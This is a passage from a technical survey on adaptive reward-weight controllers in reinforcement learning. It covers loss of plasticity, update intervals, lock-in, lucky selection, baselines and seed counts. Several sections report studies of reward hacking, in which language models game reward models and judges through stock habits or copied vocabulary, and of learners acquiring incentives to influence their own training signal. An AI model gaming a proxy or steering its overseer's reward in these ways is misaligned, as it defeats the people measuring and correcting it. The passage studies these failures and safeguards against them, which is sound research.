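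*Loss of plasticity* is a decline in a network's ability to learn from new data after earlier training. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes two related changes. The network's parameters grow, so an update of the same size has less effect, and the curvature of its loss changes. *Plasticine* (2025), a set of tools for studying the problem, describes it as worsening in proportion to how much the environment changes. If that also holds for changes in reward, a controller that keeps changing the reward weights adds to the problem even when each change is small.

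Researchers don't agree on a single cause. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) treats each change in the loss as a new task that starts from the old solution, and attributes the problem to gradients that become too small. Grieco and colleagues instead found gradients that became too large, so gradient size alone is a poor warning sign.

A controller that raises all the weights together pushes the critic's targets further from zero. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites evidence that training a network to predict values far from zero causes particularly severe loss of plasticity. This risk is another reason to make the weights add up to one.

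*Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) comes closest to testing a weight change, as it reversed the reward after each phase of training. *Successor features* predict how much of each feature of the environment the agent will encounter, much like a critic with one output per reward. In a simulated set of rooms, agents that combined successor features with a mechanism to protect old knowledge relearned earlier tasks faster than an agent whose network received new trainable parts. A complete reversal is much harsher than a 10% change in one weight, so the result is weak evidence about how often gradual changes cause trouble.

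*AltNet* (2025) divides the remedies into regularisation and resets. Regularisation restrains or perturbs the parameters during training, as an L2 penalty does. Resets give some or all of the network new random parameters, which can restore its ability to learn, but performance drops until the new parts are trained. The drops are large even when a method keeps several networks and resets one at a time, because the newly reset network sometimes chooses actions. It therefore makes sense to try resetting the noise or the critic's last layer before the whole policy.

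### Choosing the interval

The learner's response time sets the minimum interval between weight changes, and measurement noise usually lengthens it. An engineer can measure the response time and the noise with a short experiment.

1. Save a checkpoint partway through a run with fixed weights. Continue it once with the same weights and once after the largest change the controller may make, using several seeds for each.
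2. For each reward, subtract the average in the unchanged run from the average in the changed run. This removes ordinary progress and leaves the effect of the weights.
3. Count the updates until this difference reaches 90% of its final value. A learner that closes 10% of its gap per update takes 22.
4. Add enough updates to measure the performance signal. With 512 answers per batch, the difference between two pass rates had a standard error of 3.1 points. Averaging 39 batches before and after a change reduces it to 0.5 points, enough to detect an effect of 1 point.
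5. Divide the budget by the total. An interval of 61 updates allows 16 changes in a run of 1,000.

If each change is at most 10%, 16 changes can multiply a weight by about 4.6. That is enough to correct a moderately wrong weight, but not one that is wrong by a factor of 100. For an error that large, the engineer should run a small sweep to find better starting weights rather than shorten the interval between changes, which would make the measurements less reliable. Short intervals also made MORSE discard good weights. A multiplier with a proportional term can move faster than in this procedure, because the term damps oscillation.

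The learner usually responds more slowly late in training, so the experiment is worth repeating from a later checkpoint. A controller can also wait for the learner to settle instead of using a fixed interval. Freitag and colleagues smooth the task reward and fit a line to its recent history with a method that is less sensitive to outliers. They switch weights once the slope stays below 0.001 and the reward is at least 1.5 times that of a random policy. The reward threshold prevents a switch before learning has begun.

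During the main run, these curves suggest that the interval is too short:

- A reward is still rising or falling steadily in response to the last change when the next one arrives.
- The critic's error jumps after each change and hasn't returned to its earlier level by the next.
- The rewards follow the weights from one or two intervals ago more closely than the current weights.

Freezing the weights for a while tests more directly whether the learner has kept up with them. If the balance between the rewards continues to shift for several intervals, the learner was far behind.

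Flat curves can mean that the learner has settled or that it can't respond. To find out which, the engineer can train a new network on the current weights. If the new network overtakes the old one on the weighted reward, waiting longer is unlikely to help. The engineer should then check the policy's noise or entropy, and restore it if it has collapsed, before trying a partial reset.

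## When the tracked metric and the reward affect each other

Even a controller that waits for the learner to respond to each weight change can fail, because its changes affect what it measures next. It can put weight on the wrong reward, keep weights that only scored well by chance, or exploit a flaw in its performance signal. In some set-ups, training can also favour learners that steer the controller's choice of weights.

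### Lock-in

Suppose a controller gives more weight to rewards that are improving. Two rewards are equally easy to learn, and each improves by an amount equal to its weight. At every update, the controller multiplies each weight by $e^{2p}$, where $p$ is that reward's improvement, then rescales the weights to add up to one.

| Update | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.55 | 0.45 |
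| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The first reward ends up with almost all the weight only because it started slightly ahead. While the gap between the weights is small, it roughly doubles at each update, so even a gap of 0.001 caused by noise grows past 0.1 in seven updates. A rule that changes the weights less at each update slows this growth but doesn't prevent it.

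Once the learner has mastered the first reward, its progress on that reward stops and the weights start to shift back. But the learner makes almost no progress on a reward with a weight of 0.01, so the controller needs more than 50 updates to raise that weight to 0.5, compared with three when no weight can fall below 0.2.

Under lock-in, the training curves show the neglected reward flattening only after its weight falls, and runs with different seeds may favour different rewards. An engineer can check for lock-in by raising the neglected weight for a while. If the reward starts to improve, the learner could have earned it all along. MLREF's correlation score risks lock-in because a reward with little weight may hardly change during a run and so score poorly.

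### Wasted weight

Rules that favour lagging rewards avoid lock-in, since a reward loses weight as it improves, but they can waste weight on a reward that the learner can't raise.

If the learner can't earn one of the rewards, the softmax rule described earlier gives that reward more weight as the learner improves on the others. Suppose the rule weights three rewards with a temperature of 0.5, and the third stays near 0. The third reward gets 58% of the weight when the other two average 0.5, and 75% when they reach 0.9.

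The harm depends on whether that reward varies. If it is constant, it has no gradient, so plain policy gradient takes smaller steps and GRPO is unaffected. A noisy reward does more damage. Suppose the third reward varies randomly with a standard deviation of 0.1, while the two useful rewards each have a standard deviation of 0.2. The noise accounts for about 11% of the variance in the weighted reward when the weights are equal, and about 80% when the third reward has 75% of the weight.

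This problem shows up as a weight that stays high or keeps rising while its reward stays flat, whereas in lock-in the flat reward has a low weight. A cap on the weight limits the waste, and a time limit can end it. If the reward hasn't improved by more than its noise after several intervals at the cap, the controller can return the weight to its floor and try again later. The time limit matters most for rules that accumulate weight over time, because they are also prone to windup.

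### Selecting lucky results

A controller that picks the highest-scoring of several weightings favours those whose scores are too high by chance. Suppose 20 weightings are equally good and each score has a standard deviation of 5 points, which is the sampling error for a success rate near 50% measured over 100 episodes. On average, the highest score will be about 9 points above the true value.

| Equally good weightings tried | Average excess of the highest score |
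|---|---|
| 5 | 5.8 points |
| 20 | 9.3 points |
| 80 | 12.1 points |

A plot of the best score so far would therefore rise by about 6 points between the 5th trial and the 80th, even though nothing had improved. If the weightings do differ, and their true quality also has a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of 20 trials would score about 13 points above average, and half of that margin would be luck.

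In a closed loop, a lucky score also affects later decisions. If the controller's best recorded score is 9.3 points too high, a new weighting that is truly 5 points better than the one that earned it has only about a 19% chance of beating that score. The controller should therefore measure the earlier weighting again before comparing it with new candidates.

The clearest sign of this problem is a score that falls sharply when the controller repeats the measurement. New evaluation seeds change the random starting conditions of the test episodes, so they can reveal a score that came from lucky episodes, but only retraining can reveal one that came from a lucky training run. Testing all candidates in a comparison on the same seeds cancels some of the noise. The next comparison should use new seeds, or the controller may gradually fit the weights to one set of episodes.

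### Goodhart's law and a second optimiser

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In reinforcement learning this leads to *reward hacking*, in which the learner raises its reward without doing the intended task better, as in the circling bicycle example. As *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out, each added shaping reward gives the policy something new to exploit.

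The controller is a second optimiser. If it tracks the true task metric, it can reduce reward hacking by lowering the weight on an exploited reward. If it tracks a proxy, such as a judge model's score, it selects whichever weights raise the proxy, even if the increase comes from exploiting a flaw in the proxy.

For example, suppose a language model trains on correctness with weight $w$ and on style with weight $1-w$, and reaches a correctness of $\sqrt{w}$ and a style score of $\sqrt{1-w}$. The designer wants only correctness, but the judge's score also includes half the style score:

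$$P(w) = \sqrt{w} + \tfrac12\sqrt{1-w}$$

With all the weight on correctness ($w = 1$), the judge's score and correctness are both 1. The controller can raise the judge's score to 1.12 by lowering $w$ to 0.8, but correctness then falls to 0.89. The learner exploits the flaw in the judge's scoring only after the controller changes its reward.

Choosing from more candidates by proxy score can lead to a worse choice. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives a small numerical example with five possible outputs. The rarest has a probability of 0.5% and the highest proxy score, but a true value of only 0.1. The average true value of a single random output is 0.31. Drawing eight outputs and keeping the one with the highest proxy score raises this average to 0.68. With 100 draws it falls to 0.29, because the draws now often include the rare, overrated output. A controller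 that tries many weightings and keeps the one with the best proxy score runs the same risk.

True performance doesn't always rise and then fall like this. Wahi notes that a proxy that overestimates every output by the same amount still ranks them correctly, so selecting on it does no harm. The size of the gap between a proxy and an independent measure is therefore less informative than how that gap changes over training. The warning sign is a proxy that keeps rising while the independent measure stalls or falls.

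### Reward hacking in language-model training

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) observed this pattern when they trained a language model for 200 steps to write counselling replies or short stories. In both cases the reward came from a *reward model*, a network trained to predict which of two texts people prefer. They measured quality separately with the benchmarks MindEval for counselling and EQ-Bench for stories.

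The reward model's score kept rising in both tasks, but the benchmark scores fell from their peaks, MindEval from 3.69 to 3.37 and EQ-Bench from 58.9 to 54.8. The share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost zero to about 60%, and by the end nearly every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The habits also spread to the model's reasoning, which the reward model didn't score. In the story task, the share of reasoning traces that named the online forum the prompts came from grew from 1% to 59%.

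Retraining the reward model to penalise known bad habits may not stop a policy from exploiting it. Baldo and colleagues added about 15,000 comparisons that targeted the counselling model's bad habits to the original 30,000 and retrained the reward model. When they trained a policy on the new version, quality rose and fell as before, mostly through different habits. The two reward models had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test data (78.48% and 78.61%), so a standard accuracy check would not have revealed how easily a policy could exploit either one.

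Combining several reward models may not help detect reward hacking. In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025), comparing the learned reward with actual success showed clear signs of hacking. But scores from reward models trained on different parts of the data all kept rising, so disagreement between them did not clearly indicate hacking.

Reward hacking can happen without changing a model's parameters. Wahi describes a production system that searched for better prompts. One new prompt raised the share of explanations that passed a judge from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision at finding defects stayed the same. Searching over reward weights can exploit a judge in a similar way.

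Another possible warning sign is a large change in the main directions of the learner's parameter updates. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematical reasoning and found that these directions changed much more in runs with reward hacking than in clean runs. Restricting updates to directions from clean training delayed the hacking. A controller would make this sign harder to interpret, though, because changing the reward weights also changes the gradient's direction.

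### When a changing reward resists exploitation

The opposing view is that a fixed reward is easy to exploit because the learner has the whole run to find its flaws. *Toward Evaluative Thinking* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces Meta Policy Optimization (MPO), which changes the reward during training. A judge model scores the learner's answers using written grading instructions. At regular intervals, a second model reads a sample of answers and scores, looks for loopholes and revises the instructions.

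The MPO experiments used PPO to train a small language model with 1.5 billion parameters. In the essay task, the second model revised the instructions 40 times. GPT-4o then compared essays from different models in pairs. The table gives the resulting Elo ratings, in which a 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of comparisons.

| Grading instructions | 32B judge | 72B judge |
|---|---|---|
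| Revised during training (MPO) | 1168 | 1244 |
| Fixed, written by experts | 1084 | 706 |
| Fixed, MPO's starting version | 984 | 1111 |
| Fixed, refined automatically beforehand | 970 | 1050 |
| No reinforcement learning | 794 | 889 |

With the expert instructions and the larger judge, the learner often wrote only a title, which still frequently received 4 or 5 out of 5. The same failure occurred in two repeats, but these used the same random seed, so they add little evidence about how often it would happen.

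Kim, Park and colleagues also compared MPO with a fixed set of instructions that researchers had refined over more than 60 PPO runs. MPO scored 1064 against 1003 with the larger judge and 1039 against 894 with the smaller one, which suggests that it can save a lot of manual work.

MPO did not prevent reward hacking altogether. At times the learner wrote only titles, answered in Chinese or produced very short essays, and later revisions corrected these habits. On other tasks the results were less one-sided:

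- On summaries of legislation, MPO matched human-written references best but had a lower Elo rating than the automatically refined instructions, at 1079 against 1149. GPT-4o had helped to write those instructions and also judged the comparison, which may have favoured them.
- On ethical judgements, MPO agreed with human verdicts 68.6% of the time, compared with 63.8% for its fixed starting instructions.
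- On mathematics, it reached 50.4%, compared with 49.3% for the best fixed instructions. With about 5,000 problems, that difference is close to its standard error.

The reward curves can't show whether MPO is working, because its revisions to the scoring instructions add criteria and widen the scoring range. The reward can therefore rise without any improvement in the essays. Dividing by the maximum possible score removes part of this effect, but later instructions are also stricter and give the same essays lower marks. An engineer should use one fixed set of instructions to score essays saved throughout the run.

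Baldo and colleagues found similar benefits with their own changing reward, Dynalize. Every five steps, a language model reads 32 answers and can propose one new penalty for a bad habit that the reward model seems to encourage. A judge then checks every answer against the list, and the reward becomes

$$r = r_{\text{RM}} - 0.5\,n$$

where $r_{\text{RM}}$ is the reward model's score and $n$ is the number of listed habits in the answer. Dynalize drops a penalty when no sampled answer triggers it.

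| Reward | MindEval, best | MindEval, final | EQ-Bench, best | EQ-Bench, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

The reward model's scores were lower with Dynalize, so a controller using those scores would have ranked the worse policy higher. The language model GLM 5.2 both proposed the penalties and judged MindEval, which could have biased the result. But when Kimi K3 judged the replies instead, the final scores were 4.06 with Dynalize and 3.54 without it.

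MPO and Dynalize both use a model that reads the answers and looks for errors in the score, whereas the controller in the correctness example chooses changes that raise the score. Both methods can still miss flaws that the reviewing model shares with the judge. Dynalize also reacts only after a habit has appeared in several answers.

Most of the meaningful changes to MPO's essay instructions came in the first 5 to 10 revisions, so the final instructions might work just as well if fixed from the start. The same may be true of Dynalize's final list of penalties. But a new learner might find different flaws, as happened after Baldo and colleagues retrained their reward model. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) gives another reason to keep adapting: a fixed judge may become inaccurate as the learner's outputs change. At each iteration, its method recalibrates a judge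 on one part of the data before using it to score the rest.

### Can a learner influence its controller?

A learner's behaviour affects its future reward weights. If the weights stay constant within each episode and the learner trains only on that episode's return, it has no incentive to influence them, because any benefit comes in later episodes that the return doesn't include. If the weights can change within an episode, the learner can increase its return by influencing them.

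An outer loop that selects between learners can create the missing incentive. Suppose each learner has its own controller, which sets its weights in proportion to its scores on two rewards. A specialist that scores 0.9 and 0.1 gets a weighted reward of $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$, while a balanced learner that scores 0.7 on both gets 0.7. Selecting by weighted reward favours the specialist, although its average score is only 0.5. Selection therefore spreads the behaviour that produced favourable weights, even though neither learner planned it.

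*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies the general problem of *auto-induced distributional shift*, in which an algorithm's behaviour changes its own inputs. For instance, a news recommender can become more accurate by predicting its users better, or by driving away users who are hard to predict. An incentive to drive users away may exist but remain *hidden*, meaning the algorithm doesn't learn to act on it.

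One test of when such incentives stay hidden uses a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous action.

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current reward by 0.5 but lowers the next step's reward by 1. The agent learned with REINFORCE and a discount factor of zero, so it should have ignored the later loss and defected. Cooperation counts as a failure in this test because it shows that the agent is acting on an incentive the designer meant to hide.

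Krueger and colleagues found that the agents learned to defect when trained without an outer loop. The researchers then added population-based training to tune the learning rates. With large populations and short intervals between copies, the agents often learned to cooperate, even though the reward and discount factor were unchanged. In a similar supervised learning test, the outer loop led models to make a worse prediction now so that the next target would be easier to predict.

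An outer loop can lead to cooperation in two ways. If it adds up rewards over several steps, it can directly favour actions that increase later rewards. Krueger and colleagues confirmed this by using REINFORCE as the outer loop, which led to cooperation only when it counted more than one step. But population-based training produced cooperation even when it compared agents after every step. This can happen because an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated recently and is benefiting from that, so selecting for current reward also selects for cooperation.

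They also simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Over 20 trials, population-based training improved prediction accuracy sooner, but it also changed users' interests more and altered the mix of users faster. The user base typically narrowed to a single type within a few hundred steps. At equal accuracy, population-based training caused more change only above 60% accuracy. The simulation assumed that recommendations influence users, so it provides no evidence about how strongly real users respond.

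Their proposed remedy, *context swapping*, rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment, so when a learner sacrifices immediate reward, the benefit goes to whichever learner comes next. In the two simple tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen without an outer loop. However, with ten agents and copying between agents after every step, the agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. In the recommender, context swapping had no clear effect on the shift. The environments had developed different user populations, so the best recommendations differed between them.

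Rotating learners between reward controllers would have a similar drawback, because each move could abruptly change a learner's weights. It may be simpler to give all the learners in a population the same weights, calculated from their pooled scores. A learner that changes those weights then changes them for its competitors too.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) compares context swapping with other ways of removing unwanted incentives, and *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) cites Krueger and colleagues in a study of rewards that AI systems can influence. *MONA* (2025) trains agents to be short-sighted and adds a reward for actions that an overseer expects to be useful later. This can reduce multi-step reward hacking, but Krueger and colleagues' results suggest that an outer loop could restore the long-term incentive. Learners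 could plausibly come to steer a controller that adjusts reward weights, but there seems to be no published test of this.

### Safeguards for each loop

| Problem | First safeguard | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Lock-in | A floor under every weight | A slow bias towards one reward above the floor |
| Wasted weight | A cap and a time limit | A reward that becomes learnable only later |
| Selected luck | Fresh evaluation seeds | A lucky training run |
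| Gaming a proxy | A metric kept from the controller | A flaw that both metrics share |
| Steering the controller | Selection on a fixed task metric | Effects on the task metric itself |

Floors and caps also partly limit gaming. In the correctness example, a floor of 0.9 on the correctness weight would reduce the loss from 11% to 5%. Limiting the size of each change is less effective. Wahi similarly points out that limiting edits to a prompt restricts how much the text changes, but a one-line edit can still change behaviour substantially.

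The hidden metric should differ from the performance signal in how it scores answers, not just in which tasks it uses. New tasks scored by the same judge can reveal memorisation but not a weakness in the judge. The metric also becomes less independent each time someone uses it to choose weights or decide when to stop, so Wahi recommends keeping a final test set that nobody uses during development.

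A stopping rule can pause the controller when the performance signal keeps rising but the hidden metric falls. If the metric is a success rate measured over 2,500 episodes, the difference between two measurements has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so a fall of 3 points in two successive evaluations is unlikely to be chance. The rule should compare each result with the average of several earlier ones, because comparing it with the highest would cause false alarms after one lucky score. Once the rule triggers, the engineer can return to an earlier checkpoint and its reward weights.

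Wahi also describes a tripwire, a test item with a deliberately wrong reference answer. An honest attempt should fail it, so a pass suggests that the system has seen the hidden answers or that the evaluation has a bug. These items should not count towards the main score.

People should review large changes, for example whenever a weight has doubled or halved since the last review. They should check the learner's behaviour as well as the new weights, since a reasonable-looking change can have unexpected effects. Reading twenty randomly chosen answers would almost certainly reveal a habit as common as the "Okay" openings. If a habit affects only 5% of answers, a random sample of 20 would miss it about 36% of the time, and a sample of 60 about 5% of the time.

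## Testing whether the controller sped up learning

A controller can avoid every failure described so far and still produce learning no faster than good fixed weights would. To show a speed-up, an engineer needs a measure of progress that doesn't depend on the weights, the right runs to compare with, and a count of all the training each method used.

### Measuring speed with the task metric

The weighted reward can't be used to measure learning speed, because changing the weights changes its value even if the policy stays the same. Suppose a language model averages 0.9 on format and 0.3 on correctness. Its weighted reward is 0.60 with equal weights, 0.78 with 80% of the weight on format, and 0.42 with 80% on correctness. A controller that favours the weaker reward would therefore appear to do harm, while one that concentrates on the easy reward would appear to help.

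Scoring every run with the same default weights avoids this problem but favours the run that trained on those weights. The task metric is fairer, and its learning curve gives three common measures of speed: the number of steps to reach a threshold, the area under the curve (equivalent to the average over the run), and the final level.

These measures can disagree. Suppose success rises steadily from 0 to 80% over 10 million steps with fixed weights. With a controller, it rises steadily to 60% in the first 3 million steps and then climbs slowly to 70%.

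| Measure | Fixed weights | Controller |
|---|---|---|
| Steps to 50% success | 6.25 million | 2.5 million |
| Steps to 75% success | 9.4 million | Never |
| Average success over the run | 40% | 54.5% |
| Final success | 80% | 70% |

The engineer should therefore choose the threshold before seeing any curves, based on the success rate the application needs. Runs that never reach the threshold must stay in the comparison. If three runs take 4, 5 and 6 million steps to reach it and two never do, the successful runs average 5 million, but the median of all five is 6 million.

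Noise can also make a learner appear to reach the threshold early. A hopper that truly succeeds 70% of the time has about an 8% chance of scoring 80% or more in a 50-episode test, and a 56% chance of doing so at least once in ten tests. A run with more tests is more likely to pass one by luck, which favours a controller that tests the policy often. All runs should follow the same test schedule, use episodes that the controller never sees, and count as successful only when the average of several tests passes the threshold.

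The task metric may be a poor guide to what the designer wants. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares methods that rewrite the reward between runs, as Eureka does. Of 67 policies trained on HumanoidBench, a set of simulated humanoid tasks, nine earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward. Two human raters judged all nine unnatural. Two hand-written policies scored about as well by hopping while facing backwards and by rocking in place. Watching a few episodes from each run would reveal such behaviour.

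### Five comparison runs

Each comparison run rules out a different explanation for the controller's success.

| Comparison run | Explanation ruled out if the controller does better |
|---|---|
| Default fixed weights | The defaults were already good enough |
| Best fixed weights from a sweep | Better fixed weights would have done as well |
| New run on the controller's final weights | Only the final weights mattered |
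| New run that replays the recorded weights | The same changes would have worked without feedback |
| Random schedule of equal variability | Any changes of that size would have helped |

A replay needs a new random seed, because deterministic code with the same seed repeats the original run. If the engineer has recorded ten runs, each new learner can follow a schedule recorded with a different seed. Suppose one hopper learns to balance after 1 million steps and another after 3 million. A controller can change the weights after each one learns to balance, while a replayed schedule will often change them too early or too late. If the replay does as well, later runs can use the schedule without the controller.

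For a controller that multiplies the weights by a factor at each update, shuffling the recorded factors gives a suitable random schedule. Factors of 1.1, 1.1 and 0.8 multiply to 0.968 in any order, so the changes have the same sizes and lead to the same final weights. (Floors and caps can break this equality.)

*Self-Tuning Networks* (2019) includes most of these comparisons, but in supervised learning, where the controller adjusted a language model's *dropout rate* instead of a reward weight. The dropout rate is the share of the network's units that training randomly switches off to prevent overfitting. The table gives *perplexity*, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

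| Dropout rate | Validation perplexity | Test perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Best fixed rate, 0.68 | 85.83 | 83.19 |
| Random noise around 0.68 | 85.87 | 82.29 |
| Regular oscillation around 0.68 | 85.29 | 82.15 |
| Controller's final rate, 0.78 | 89.65 | 86.90 |
| Controller | 82.58 | 79.02 |
| Replay of the controller's schedule | 82.87 | 79.93 |

The replay kept 91% of the controller's gain over the best fixed rate on validation data and 78% on test data. Most of the benefit therefore came from the schedule rather than from reacting to the particular run. The table doesn't show the spread between runs, so the gap between the replay and the controller could be chance.

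The new run with dropout fixed at the controller's final rate did worse than the best fixed rate, because low dropout was better early in training and high dropout later. The controller's gain on validation data was 3.25 over the best fixed rate, but would have appeared to be 7.07 if the only comparison had been with its own final rate. With BiPaRS, by contrast, new policies learned faster on the final weights than the original ones had under the controller. An engineer can't predict which pattern will occur, so both a sweep and a final-weights run are worth including.

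### What published comparisons leave out

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Training Wheels*, trained a PPO "teacher" to set the weights on three or four auxiliary rewards for a robot that was also learning with PPO. They report that training was 35% faster on navigation through narrow spaces and threefold faster on off-road driving than with expert-chosen weights.

| Method | Navigation success | Off-road success |
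|---|---|---|
| Expert fixed weights | 80.32% | 34.44% |
| Randomly changing weights | 76.15% | 12.22% |
| Conventional planner, no learning | 71.01% | 53.33% |
| Adaptive teacher | 82.67% | 76.67% |

The random weights are a useful control, and their poor results make it unlikely that just any variation in the weights would have helped. But the comparison doesn't include a sweep, a final-weights run or a replay. On the off-road task, even the planner beat the expert weights by 19 percentage points, so those weights may have been easy to improve on. The navigation gain of 2.35 points is about the size of the standard deviation reported for each method.

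Wang and colleagues also tested the policies on physical robots. The teacher's policy succeeded in five of five trials, and the policy trained with the expert weights succeeded in two of five. If the policies were equally good and seven of the ten trials succeeded, a result this favourable to the teacher would occur by chance about 8% of the time.

Random weights did much better in supervised multi-task learning, where one network learns several tasks and the weights apply to their losses. *Reasonable Effectiveness of Random Weighting* (2021) drew new weights at every update and matched adaptive methods, which earlier studies had compared mainly with equal weights. Weights that change at every update largely average out, so random weights do well only if their average is a good weighting, which may be why they failed on the robots.

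Stronger baselines have removed apparent gains elsewhere too. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, compared specialised multi-task optimisers with an unweighted sum of the losses. When they added standard regularisation to the unweighted sum and reported the variation between runs, no specialised method consistently beat it in supervised or reinforcement learning. They also found that several earlier papers reported results on validation data, which makes overfitting easier. These experiments balanced separate tasks rather than several rewards for one task, so they don't show that reward controllers are useless.

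Studies of reward controllers usually compare against default weights, but many, including those of MORSE and DERL, leave out a sweep with the same total training. Final-weights runs are less common than default weights, and replays seem to be the rarest. Bahrpeyma recommends comparing a changing shaping reward with no shaping, the best fixed potential and a version with adaptation frozen, but notes that an audit of how many published studies do this is still needed.

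### Adaptive multipliers against 25 fixed ones

In *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) made an unusually thorough comparison of Lagrange multipliers with fixed weights. They trained PPO on Safety-Gymnasium tasks with multipliers that were fixed, updated by plain gradient steps or updated by PID control. The version revised in March 2026 covers eight tasks, with 25 fixed multipliers per task and ten seeds per setting. The 2,480 runs lasted 35 million steps each and took about 57,000 core-hours in total.

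No update rule was consistently best, and the ranking depended on the cost limit. The table shows how often each method had the highest return among those whose average cost met the limit.

| Method | Best in how many of 16 task and limit combinations |
|---|---|
| Gradient update | 7 |
| PID control | 6 |
| Best fixed multiplier | 2 |
| No method met the limit | 1 |

These counts may overstate how well the automatic rules did. Spoor and colleagues chose the "best" fixed multiplier by finding where a smoothed curve of cost crossed the limit, but training with that multiplier often produced a cost far from the limit. In one case the cost was only 4.75 when the limit was 25, so the learner was probably giving up reward for more safety than the designer had asked for. Choosing directly among the tested multipliers, and then retraining with the best one on new seeds, would have made the comparison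 fairer to the fixed weights.

The first version of the study covered only four tasks, with a limit of 25, and trained the runs with fixed multipliers for 10 million steps. It concluded that automatic updates could match and sometimes exceed the best fixed multiplier. The gradient update matched it on the two simpler tasks, circling and reaching a goal, and did better on pressing buttons and pushing a box. The later results still support adapting the multiplier, but not one update rule over another.

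The first version also explains how an adaptive multiplier can help. The multiplier started at 0.001, so the learner first pursued reward with almost no penalty and then corrected its violations. With a fixed multiplier, the learner was cautious from the start. If this is the whole explanation, a schedule that raises the multiplier from zero should work equally well, and a replay would test that.

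PID control was tested with only one setting, which is too few for a fair trial. In the first version, its proportional and integral gains were both 0.0001 and its derivative gain was zero. With these gains, a steady violation of 25 adds 0.0025 to the integral term at each update, so the term needs 1,000 updates, or 20 million steps, to reach 2.5. Most of the fixed multipliers tested on the goal task were higher than that. The PID runs never met the limit on this task, possibly because the gain was too low. The same setting worked better on the pushing task, where the share of steps with violations after first reaching the limit was 2.2% with PID control, compared with 20.8% with the gradient update.

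### Counting all the training

A controller's test episodes also use simulation steps, so they count toward its total. Suppose a learner with a controller reaches the threshold after 6 million training steps and the controller uses another 2 million for evaluation, for a total of 8 million. With the best fixed weights, the learner needs 10 million steps. The controller therefore saves 20% if the engineer already knows those weights. If the engineer has to find them with 25 runs of 10 million steps each, the sweep uses 250 million steps, and training with the controller takes about 3% as many.

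The second figure is the relevant one for a new task, but it applies only if the controller works at its first setting and the sweep runs every weighting to the end.

| Method | Total steps |
|---|---|
| Known best fixed weights | 10 million |
| Controller, first setting works | 8 million |
| Controller, ten settings tried | 80 million |
| Sweep that drops weak weightings early | 84 million |
| Full sweep of 25 weightings | 250 million |

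The lower-compute sweep trains all 25 weightings for a ninth of the full length, then the best eight for a third, and then the best three in full, restarting from scratch at each stage. It takes about as much compute as trying ten settings for the controller. It is prone to short-horizon bias, because it can drop weightings that learn slowly at first but would do best in a full run.

Spoor and colleagues needed 250 runs per task to sweep the fixed multipliers, compared with ten for one update rule at one cost limit. But each fixed run shows what cost its multiplier leads to, so researchers can use the same sweep to choose a multiplier for any limit in the range it covers. An automatic rule needs new runs for each limit.

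The steps used by the sweep matter less if the engineer trains the same task repeatedly. Over 100 runs in the example, the full sweep and later training on its best weights average 12.4 million steps per run, compared with 8 million for the controller.

The number of training steps doesn't fully show how much computing or time a method needs. With 25 machines, the full sweep takes about as long as a single run, so it may finish almost as soon as the controller while using far more electricity. The time per step also differs between methods, as it does when Lu and colleagues' method computes separate gradients. In one of Kurin and colleagues' experiments, training took 15 hours with the plain sum and 9 days with PCGrad, a method that adjusts conflicting gradients. A study should therefore report steps, total computing time and elapsed time.

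### How many seeds are enough

Each training run counts as one data point. Testing one policy for 1,000 episodes measures that policy precisely but doesn't show how the method would do with another seed. The engineer should therefore calculate a bootstrap interval by resampling runs, not the episodes within them.

Suppose training takes 8 million steps on average with the controller and 10 million with fixed weights, and the standard deviation across seeds is 2 million steps for both. The table gives the 95% confidence interval for the reduction in steps, assuming the observed averages match the true ones.

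| Seeds per method | 95% interval for the steps saved |
|---|---|
| 3 | −2.5 to 6.5 million |
| 5 | −0.9 to 4.9 million |
| 10 | 0.1 to 3.9 million |
| 20 | 0.7 to 3.3 million |

With five seeds, the results are compatible with a controller that slows learning down. With ten, the interval barely excludes zero, and about 17 per method are needed for an 80% chance of detecting a saving of this size. The interval should be for the difference between the two methods, because their separate intervals can overlap even when the difference is clear.

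The final comparison needs different seeds from those used to choose the weights or the controller's settings, because the winner was probably lucky on those seeds. Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024) set a good example in *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape*. They scored each candidate over three seeds, repeated the whole search five times and retrained each of the five winners on ten new seeds. Each result therefore comes from 50 new runs and reflects variation between searches as well as between training runs.

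### Equal tuning effort

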